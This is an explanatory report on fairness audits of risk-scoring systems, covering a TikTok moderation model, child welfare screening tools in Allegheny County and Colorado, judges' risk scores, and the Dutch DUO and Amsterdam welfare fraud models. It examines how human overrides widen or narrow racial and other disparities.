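Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, tried to find the stage at which a moderation system starts to treat languages differently. They audited MTikGuard, a published system that filters out TikTok clips unsafe for children. MTikGuard transcribes a clip's speech and on-screen text into one passage and keeps only the first 64 word pieces, the fragments that language models split text into. It then encodes the text and the video separately and combines the two encodings to decide whether to flag the clip.

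The test set had 790 clips: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 whose language the software couldn't confidently detect.

| Stage | Clips available for the test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Text cut-off | 790 | The median Vietnamese clip keeps 57.4% of its text, the median English clip 76.2% (p = 0.042) |
| Encoding | 790 | A simple classifier can recover the language group from the encoded text (score of 0.71, against 0.30 by chance) but not from the encoded video (0.34, against 0.33) |
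| Decision | 58 | The system wrongly flags 16.7% of harmless clips in the undetected group and 8.7% of those in English (p = 0.59) |

The last test has few clips because a false-positive rate counts only harmless ones and the test compares only two groups. The undetected group had 12 harmless clips, and the system flagged 2 of them. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that a test this small had about an 11% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they observed. The Vietnamese rate was 9.9%, close to the English rate.

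The finding about encoding is the least worrying. A model that processes both Vietnamese and English will naturally represent which language a text is in, and this doesn't show that it treats either language unfairly.

The cut-off is a more plausible source of harm, though the explanation for it is incomplete. Subasi and Chudziak attribute it to how the software splits words, because Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character than English. But the medians in the table imply that a typical Vietnamese clip has about 111 pieces, a third more than the 84 or so in a typical English clip. Word splitting accounts for only about a quarter of that difference. The Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text, although the measured difference in text length was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

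Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the system with a higher limit, so it isn't clear whether the lost text changes any decisions. The effect may be small, because no group's error rate moved by more than about two percentage points when they removed either all the speech or all the on-screen text. Removing the video eliminated the gap between groups, but only because the system flagged every clip.

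The audit covers one system, which Subasi and Chudziak had to rebuild because its processed training data was never public. Still, the audit shows that the easiest place to detect a disparity may not be where it does the most harm. The decision is what matters to the person who posted the clip, but the auditor has the least data there. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 10% and 15%, an auditor would need nearly 700 harmless clips in each language, and this test set has 200 in total.

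## Social workers and judges who may override a risk score

A moderation filter acts on its own scores, but many public agencies give a score to a person who may override it. Overrides can lead to unfair decisions from a fair score, or fairer decisions from an unfair one, depending on how many flagged cases the person drops and how many unflagged cases she acts on.

### What overrides do to a score

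For any group, the share of cases that end in action is

flagged share × (1 − share of flags dropped) + unflagged share × share of unflagged cases added

Suppose a score flags 30% of each of two groups, but the reviewers treat the groups differently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 30% | 30% |
| Flags dropped by reviewers | 10% | 30% |
| Unflagged cases added | 10% | 5% |
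| Flagged and upheld | 27% | 21% |
| Unflagged but acted on | 7% | 3.5% |
| Final action rate | 34% | 24.5% |

The score's selection-rate ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.72 because group B is selected less often. This disadvantages group B when selection leads to a job interview, and group A when it leads to an investigation, as in child protection or the Dutch fraud checks on student grants. An auditor who reviewed only the dropped flags would miss 3.5 percentage points of the 9.5-point gap between the groups, because that part of the gap comes from cases the score never flagged.

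A smaller gap after human review is weak evidence of good judgment, because reviewers can also shrink a gap without trying to. If they drop the same share of flags in both groups, and add the same share of unflagged cases, the final gap is the score's gap multiplied by (1 − share dropped − share added). Suppose a score flags 50% of one group and 30% of another, and reviewers drop 20% of flags and add 20% of unflagged cases in both. The final rates are 50% and 38%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 12. Reviewers who decided every case by coin toss would drop half the flags and add half the unflagged cases, which would remove the gap.

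### The hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score on its child welfare hotline since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, but staff can decide whether to investigate other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. For these, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches county records, estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. (The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed staff the higher of the two scores.) A caseworker recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. At the highest scores the default is to investigate, but the supervisor can override it by documenting a reason.

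Allegheny County wanted more consistent decisions. According to its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff without the tool had been turning away 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The table splits their figures between the two kinds of override.

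| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 15 or more | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Flags dropped by staff | 31% | 35% |
| Unflagged cases added | 45% | 40% |
| Investigated | 61.8% | 52.8% |

The score alone would have produced a racial gap of 20 percentage points, and the workers who used it produced a gap of 9. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the workers reduced the disparity, which is true of the totals. The gap narrowed because workers departed from the score so often, even though they were less likely to drop a flag for a Black child and more likely to add a Black child whom the score had not flagged. If they had applied their average rates to both groups, dropping 33% of flags and adding 42% of unflagged cases, the gap would have been about 5 points.

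These figures don't show that workers were harsher on Black families either. The top band, where investigation is the default, held 52% of the flagged Black children and 44% of the flagged white children. Supervisors overrode that default for only 21% of children, so one would expect them to drop a smaller share of the Black children's flags.

Interviews with nine caseworkers and four supervisors suggest that they had reasons for overriding the score. Many interviewees thought it was too high for families with long county records and too low for families who used private doctors and therapists. In one case the researchers observed, the score was 20, but the caseworker saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. In another, the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended investigating because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, past truancy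 and untreated dental problems. Five caseworkers said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome."

Some of these overrides may not have been real. Until December 2017, a software fault gave staff the wrong scores for some referrals. Cheng and colleagues analyzed the corrected scores, so some workers who appear to have rejected a score had seen a different one.

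### Compared with what?

County officials called the research "hypothetical" and said that social workers can always override the tool, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. City Journal also called the comparison strange, since the county never uses the score without human input. The objection is fair if the question is how the tool affected families. But an auditor who tested only the score would have reported the 20-point gap, so the comparison does show how misleading an audit of a single component can be.

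To judge the tool's effect on families, we need to compare the same office before and after it had the tool. After the county gave the researchers corrected data in April 2022, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
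|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held, but the raw gap was almost the same with the tool as without it. The new data also weakened the comparison with the score alone. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the staff carried out. In the corrected data, that cut-off would have led to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children, while the staff investigated 47%. The score looked more accurate than the staff in the first analysis but slightly less accurate in the second, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

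Evaluations that compare children with similar characteristics find a larger improvement. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises two of them. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford carried out one for the county, and the economist Katherine Rittenhouse wrote the other with the tool's two lead developers. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

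| Step | Share of Black–white gap removed, Stanford | Share removed, Rittenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 32% | 46%* |
| County opens a case | 92%* | 91%* |
| Removal from home | 100% (within six months) | 73%* (within three months) |

The gap shrank most at the steps after staff saw the score. The county doesn't share the score beyond call screening, so the score can't have directly influenced those later decisions. The most likely explanation is that it changed which families staff investigated, so the Black and white families who reached the later steps were more alike. Other reforms could also have contributed, because the county changed several policies in the same period. But they probably don't explain most of the 92% reduction. Among abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of any score, the gap in opened cases shrank by only 15%.

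The final version of the second study, Rittenhouse (2026), again finds smaller gaps in investigations and removals, and its error analysis suggests that both Black and white children benefited. The developers' involvement calls for some caution, but the Stanford results are consistent with these findings.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. To avoid this problem, Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose which families in a large Colorado county would have a score available. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, read out the new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. For families in the treatment group, the team could look up a score from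 1 to 20 that predicted removal from home within two years. For the others, the screen showed no score. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The researchers then tracked the children through statewide hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the tool's developers had used.

Children in the treatment group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068), and the data are consistent with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The evidence is slightly stronger for a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), with declines in all six components. The trial found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals, though it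 was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

Teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and high-scoring children at roughly the same rate as low-scoring ones. If the score had flagged the top 30%, the teams would have dropped about 70% of its flags and added about 30% of the rest. Those shares sum to about one, so by the override formula, almost none of the score's gap between groups or its predictive power would have passed directly into the decisions.

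The tool seems to have helped teams choose better *among* children with similar scores. Among children who scored 20 and whom the team didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above with the tool. Investigators, who didn't see the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Teams mentioned family structure and changes over time more often in their notes when a score was available. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, which wasn't included in the score. The benefits came almost entirely from complex reports, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

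Among children with below-median risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With the tool, the rates were similar. But Black children made up about 4% of the sample, or 170 children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. A rate based on 23 children has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the 60-point gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but its exact size is unreliable. Across all scores, the tool reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 points, though this estimate is imprecise.

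Harm also fell more for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for others. The estimates imply that the tool cut these disparities in harm by 50 to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, but Grimon and Mills traced it to a software error and withdrew it. Allegheny County's summary of the research still marks the Colorado reduction in hospitalisation disparities as significant.

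The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because some reports legally require an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores:

- Where the workers and the score agreed, they used the child's actual outcome.
- Where only the workers wanted an investigation, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without one. This favours the algorithm.
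- Where only the score called for an investigation, they tried a range of assumptions about how much it would have helped.

Under realistic assumptions, workers with the tool did better than this favourable version of the algorithm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Estimating who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions. The score alone would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers made without the tool. This is similar to the Allegheny finding, though from a different county with a different population, and in neither case did anyone observe the algorithm acting alone.

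### The choices inside Allegheny's score

A worker who can override a risk score sees the score but not the design decisions behind it. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights questions, published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of those decisions in Allegheny's model. It examines how the developers combined scores within a family, which records they used, and whether a family's past could ever stop affecting its score. The auditors had the model's weights and most of its training data, so they could change a design decision and measure the effect.

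The tool scores each child but gives the family the highest of those scores. If three siblings score 5, 10 and 18, the family gets an 18, even if the report concerns only the child who scored 5. This works like the moderation system that hides a comment if any classifier flags it. If every child had a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of a high score and a family with three would have a 39% chance. Siblings share much of their history, so the real increase is smaller.

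When the auditors scored each child separately, Black and other families had similar shares of children at nearly every score. But the county labels a whole household high-risk if anyone in it scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. This rule labeled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of others. Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size, so family size doesn't explain the gap. The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although staff used it on families. When measured on families, the tool sometimes had more false alarms and larger racial differences in performance.

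The auditors also looked at records that are permanent. A parent who once spent a night in the county jail will always have such a record, even if no conviction followed.

| Someone in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| In the juvenile probation system | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

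To test whether the model needed such records, the auditors retrained it without them. They measured accuracy as how often the model ranks a child whom the county later removed above one it didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.739. It scored 0.737 both without the juvenile probation records and without any of the "ever" variables. Removing the probation records would have reduced by more than 10% the share of families with such records whom the tool labelled high-risk.

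Behavioural health records, which can reveal a disability, had a similar role. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used public mental health or addiction services. Scores were up to 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used them. Families who pay for private treatment leave no such record. Removing these variables barely changed the model's accuracy either.

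The audit provides strong evidence that accuracy didn't require these choices, but weaker evidence that reversing them would do much to reduce racial disparities. Among reports that listed five or more people, the county's high-risk rule recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever" variables narrowed this gap only from 17.4 points to 15.6. Both results probably arise because the remaining variables contain much of the same information. A county that wanted to close the gap would have to change more than a few inputs, and might start with the household rule.

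The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published. The county did defend its use of disability data to the Associated Press, saying that the data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities may need extra support (Ho and Burke). The developers deferred to the county's answers. WESA (2023) reported that federal civil rights lawyers were considering how the tool might affect people with disabilities.

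The county's reply doesn't answer the audit's objection, because a variable can predict removals and still add almost nothing to a model that has hundreds of others. The reply also doesn't settle what the outcome measures, since the tool predicts the county's own decisions, which depend partly on the tool.

An ethical review for the county had found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. That is a reasonable argument for using a score instead of unaided judgment, but a weak one for including a particular variable when the difference in accuracy is 0.002. The audit covers a version in use in 2021. Allegheny County has since replaced that version but still uses the tool, which it describes as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it.

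Hotline staff interviewed by Cheng and colleagues discounted high scores for families with long county records, trying to correct for some of these choices. But the tool doesn't show how much of a score comes from a jail record and how much from repeated reports of neglect, so staff have to guess.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

In Kentucky, a bail reform used risk scores to set a recommended default for each defendant. The economist Albright found that judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. Cheng and colleagues, describing the same study, say the judges' decisions after the reform were more racially unequal than both the recommendations and the judges' own earlier decisions. In Allegheny, by contrast,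 staff decisions were less racially unequal than the score's and about as unequal as the staff's own earlier decisions.

A racial difference in override rates could have a cause other than bias, as it might in Allegheny, where the flagged Black children had higher scores. Albright's comparison with similar white defendants helps rule out such causes, but the judges may have known something about the defendants that the records omit.

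Virginia is a less clear case. Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened when the state introduced risk scores for sentencing in felony cases. The scores influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The state did not get the public safety gains that the tool's designers had expected.

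Leniency towards young defendants could reduce racial disparities, though critics sometimes group Virginia with Kentucky as evidence that discretion undoes the benefits of a score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. If a score counts youth as a risk, a judge who disregards that part of it will, other things being equal, reduce the score's racial gap. Whether the whole process becomes fairer then depends on how judges treat Black and white defendants of the same age.

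In many courts, risk scores may matter less than their supporters or critics expect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. In one randomised trial, giving a judge scores from a widely used pretrial tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

Lee and colleagues found something similar in university admissions. They built two equally accurate models for a selective US university and randomly chose which model's score to show for each of 19,545 applications. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants who got the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. This is reassuring for applicants whom one model happened to underrate, but it also means the university could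 have spent a lot of effort making its model fairer without changing whom it admitted.

### Why discretion helped in one place and hurt in another

Part of the difference comes from how large a gap each algorithm had to begin with. Allegheny's score had a gap of about 18 points in the corrected data, so frequent overrides would have narrowed it even if workers had ignored race and circumstances. When a recommendation has a small gap, there is little to narrow, and any difference in how often judges override it shows up in the final decisions. Whether people appear to have "reduced" or "increased" an algorithm's bias therefore depends heavily on how biased it was at the start. The initial gap doesn't explain why Kentucky's judges did worse than their earlier record, or why Colorado's children were healthier.

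Private information is the best-supported explanation for the benefits in child protection. In both counties, the people deciding knew what the caller had just alleged, while the score reflected little or none of it. The Colorado agency deliberately kept the tool's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own expertise still mattered. Evidence from another field also suggests that people use information a model lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who helped students at risk of dropping out. They estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information outside the algorithm's data, such as money troubles or family circumstances. Their statistical test can't prove that the advisers targeted help well, but the advisers' notes are consistent with good targeting.

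Judges also have information that a risk model lacks, but it may be less useful than what social workers have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. A caller's account of what happened to a child yesterday bears directly on whether to investigate today, whereas a defendant's manner during a hearing is much weaker evidence of whether he will return to court and is more open to stereotyping.

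Teamwork may also help. Colorado's teams had to agree unanimously, and in Allegheny a caseworker and a supervisor both reviewed each report and often consulted colleagues, whereas judges usually set bail alone. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams improved equity more on some measures, but the county didn't assign team sizes at random, and the study couldn't detect a difference in harm. The evidence is suggestive, and a trial that randomly assigned some cases to one worker and others to a team could settle the question fairly cheaply.

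The role of incentives is harder to assess. Judges can expect criticism if someone they release commits a violent crime, but few people notice when they detain a defendant unnecessarily. That could explain why judges override towards harsher conditions, but not by itself why they do it more for Black defendants. Social workers face a similar imbalance, since a child's death after an ignored report is far more visible than a needless investigation. Some overrides were also disagreements about the goal rather than mistakes, because Virginia's judges weren't simply trying to predict reoffending and Allegheny's staff weren't trying to predict removals.

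A heavy workload could make a risk score more useful, or it could lead workers to rely on the score too much. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's human services department, defended the tool to the Associated Press by saying that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with such poor information. A score that replaces a slow search through records frees time for the harder parts of a case, which fits the Colorado results. But a worker with too many cases could also save time by accepting every score, and any gaps in the scores would then affect decisions about families.

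Staff turnover could have the same effect. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 case study of a child abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced. The study found no sign that this relationship differed by the child's race. But workers who follow a score more closely pass on more of any gap it contains. If Allegheny's experienced staff left and their replacements accepted most of the tool's recommendations, the gap in investigations could rise from about 7 points towards 18 even if the tool stayed the same.

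## Dutch fraud checks on welfare and student grants

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, also let its staff depart from a risk score, which it used from 2012 to 2023 to look for students who claimed the larger grant for living away from their parents while living at home. The staff's choices roughly tripled the disparity that the score had created. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer system for checking welfare applications. It removed a bias it had measured in its model, but when the city used the model on new applicants, a bias appeared in the opposite direction.

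### DUO's risk score

DUO gave every recipient a score between 0 and 180, using a formula described in Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), the first of two audits by a Dutch foundation:

score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ is higher for younger students and those living closer to their parents. R₃ adjusts for mismatches in the records about age and time away from home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. If R₂ and R₃ add up to 70, a student at the lowest vocational levels scores 84 and a university student scores 56, so only the vocational student is high risk.

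The formula doesn't use ethnicity or country of birth, but two of its inputs are closely related to them. In 2014, 63% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe, compared with 13% at university. Recipients with this background also tended to live closer to their parents. Their higher average age lowered their scores, but not enough to offset the other two effects.

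Officials chose the criteria in 2010, based largely on experience and common sense. They set the weights using data on 934 students, but there is no record of how they picked those students.

### What each step added

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) followed the 2014 recipients through the process. The last column, calculated from the shares, shows how likely students with a non-European background were to reach each stage, relative to all other students.

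| Stage | Students | Share with non-European background | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | 1.0 |
| Has a high-risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Gets a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.1 |
| Visit leads to no finding of misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
| DUO finds misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% | 22 |

The score doubled the likelihood, staff selection then roughly tripled it, and the visit outcomes multiplied it by a further 3.6. The last step, the objection procedure, made little difference. Students with a non-European background lodged 85.2% of the objections in 2014, close to their share of the findings, and DUO upheld objections equally often for all groups.

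DUO could visit only a small share of the students whom the score flagged, so staff had a lot of discretion. They selected 11.5% of the high-risk students with a non-European background and 2.3% of the other high-risk students. In the terms of the earlier override calculation, they dropped about 88% of flags in the first group and 98% in the second.

Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, but it didn't investigate what caused the difference. A plausible explanation is the working instructions, which told staff to look for students registered near their parents, even though these students already had higher risk scores for that reason. Students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. DUO also exempted student houses, after checks on 366 of their residents in Groningen found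 little misuse and were difficult to carry out. Staff could also see students' names. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), the accounting firm PwC, which investigated for the education ministry, said that staff would check more often in areas with many immigrants.

An audit of the 2019 risk scores alone would have missed the problem, because students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, but 3.6 times as likely to be selected by staff. The 0.9 figure is misleading because DUO couldn't calculate a distance for students whose parents' address was unknown and put them in a separate category. Of the 11,260 students in that category, 71% had a non-European background. Among students with a known distance, those with a non-European background were about 1.4 times as likely as the rest to get a high-risk score.

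### Measuring background without individual records

DUO doesn't record where students or their parents come from, so the first audit couldn't measure this disparity. Algorithm Audit decided against using public figures on the population of each postcode because the students in an area may differ from its other residents.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's records to its own data on country of birth. It gave the auditors only totals for groups of students, such as everyone whom staff had selected for a check. It rounded these totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten. The shares in the table come from counts of all recipients rather than guesses based on names or neighbourhoods. The categories still miss some students with family origins abroad, because a student whose grandparents were born abroad counts as Dutch if both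 parents were born in the Netherlands.

A second analysis, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), did have to estimate students' backgrounds. It tested whether software could find the disadvantaged students without any data on origin. The software grouped students with similar education, age and distance into clusters that differed in their rates of high-risk scores. For each cluster, the researchers then estimated the share of students with a non-European background. They averaged the known shares for each combination of the three characteristics, weighted by how much of the cluster had that combination. For example, if 30% of a cluster have a combination where 60% of students have a non-European background, and 70% have one where 20% do, the estimate is 32%.

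The software found three clusters, in which 3%, 19% and 50% of students had high-risk scores. The estimated shares of students with a non-European background in those clusters were 10%, 17% and 41%, respectively. An auditor can therefore use the method to decide where to look, but it can't detect staff treating two students differently when both have the same education, age and distance.

### Fraud turns up where officials look

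Suppose 4% of the students in each of two equally large groups misuse the grant. An agency visits 300 random students from group A and 50 from group B, and on average catches 12 students in group A and 2 in group B. Group A then accounts for 86% of known misuse, although both groups misuse the grant at the same rate. If the agency uses those cases to decide what looks suspicious, it will visit even more students from group A the next year.

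Comparing the share of visits that find misuse avoids this mistake, since that share is 4% in both groups. But the comparison works only if the students visited are representative of their group, and DUO's staff didn't choose them at random.

DUO's counts imply that it found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and 17% of visits to others. Excessive checks can't fully explain the large number of findings in the first group, although Algorithm Audit mostly attributes it to them. This group received 63% of visits and would have had the same share of findings if visits had found misuse equally often in both groups, but its share was 86%. The students whom staff picked from this group may have misused the grant more often, or inspectors and officials may have judged them more harshly. The auditors couldn't examine the visits themselves. A finding of misuse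 is also not proof, since Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) reports that DUO lost one in four court cases.

Random checks could show how common misuse is in each group, but DUO's sample was too small. In 2014, it found misuse among 3.6% of 387 randomly chosen students. About 85 of the 387 would have had a non-European background, and at the average rate only three of those 85 would have misused the grant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 6%, DUO would have needed about 750 students from each group. If 3.6% was the true overall rate, about 9,000 recipients misused the grant in 2014, and the 1,240 whom DUO caught provide little information about the rest.

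The random samples also supported the score only in part. Some distances from the parents' home were associated with misuse in both years, but Algorithm Audit found no consistent evidence for using education or age.

### Warnings, apologies and repayments

Lawyers suspected bias before anyone measured it. In a survey reported by Erasmus Magazine, they said that 367 of the 376 students they had defended in these cases had a migration background. DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that lawyers in two court cases in 2021 and 2022 had warned DUO about possible ethnic profiling, and that one lawyer, Rudolf van der Ham, asked DUO for its risk profile and never heard back. Algorithm Audit, by contrast, found no sign that lawyers, journalists or members of parliament had pointed out the risk of bias, even though the criteria had been public since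 2012.

Education minister Robbert Dijkgraaf stopped use of the profile in 2023, and the government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In a parliamentary debate that month, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Fraudebestrijding door DUO* (2024), the MP Sandra Beckerman asked why the apology didn't extend to students whom DUO had wrongly accused of fraud. Dijkgraaf replied that the warnings and the investigation had concerned whether the process was fair. But Beckerman had identified a separate harm, because even a fair process can accuse innocent people.

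Amnesty International objected in *Profiled without protection* (2024) that the system also made vocational students more likely to be flagged. DUO had written this disparity into the formula, so no audit was needed to find it.

In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid. The next month the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. DUO's *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026* reports that repayments began in September 2025 with the simpler cases.

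### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare officials believed they could build a model that would prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, according to an account republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city carried out privacy, human rights and ethical assessments, and gave journalists several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published their investigation of the model in June 2025.

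Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that used 15 facts about an applicant, none of which was gender or ethnicity, to predict whether an application deserved investigation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while rejecting a larger share of those it investigated.

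Whether the original model was biased against people without Dutch nationality depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants. The fourth shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. Choosing which measure to equalise is a value judgment. The city chose the second, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups.

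The largest disparity found was between nationalities. When the city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants in the old files deserved investigation. If each of those 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19, the non-Western total is still 100, but the share deserving investigation is 52.5%. Similar weights raise the Western share to 52.5% as well, so the model has less reason to treat facts associated with nationality as suspicious. (The city's actual weights worked in the same direction, but these numbers are invented.)

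On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the two groups differed more than before in the share of their flags that were mistaken, and the disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the city hadn't tried to protect, also grew.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model mostly increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than staff had been at finding applications that deserved one. In November the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

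Investigations probably increased because more than half of the training cases were labeled as deserving investigation, while staff had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. If a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that a case deserves investigation when half of all cases do, it means only about a 9% chance when 7% do, assuming the cases are otherwise alike. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this part of the problem by raising the threshold.

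The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The lower share of suspicious applications probably didn't cause it. In the table's data, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants deserved investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. Equalising the false positive share in such data leaves each innocent non-Dutch applicant at higher risk than an innocent Dutch one. If most applicants in both groups are innocent, as they probably were in the pilot, that higher risk should bring back the old bias instead of reversing it.

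Something else must have changed, such as who applied, how their circumstances related to mistakes in their applications, or how staff judged the flagged files. The city admitted that its labels for "investigation-worthy" were open to interpretation. Chance may also have contributed, and it is hard to rule out because Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the pilot's results. The reweighting had corrected a relationship in old files, and that relationship was not guaranteed to hold for new applicants.

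Another weakness of the old files was that they described people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. If those caseworkers suspected one group too readily, the model could learn to do the same, much as DUO's weights could have reflected earlier choices about whom to check. The pilot's result was also harder to interpret because the model completely replaced human screening, so the city couldn't compare the two over the same months. Randomly assigning applications, as in the Colorado trial, would have allowed that comparison.

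### Whether to search at all

A state commission set up after an earlier scandal over childcare benefits recommends that the government stop profiling people in this way and instead check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* (June 2026). The commission argues that such checks are easier to explain, carry less risk of discrimination and could save the government compensation costs.

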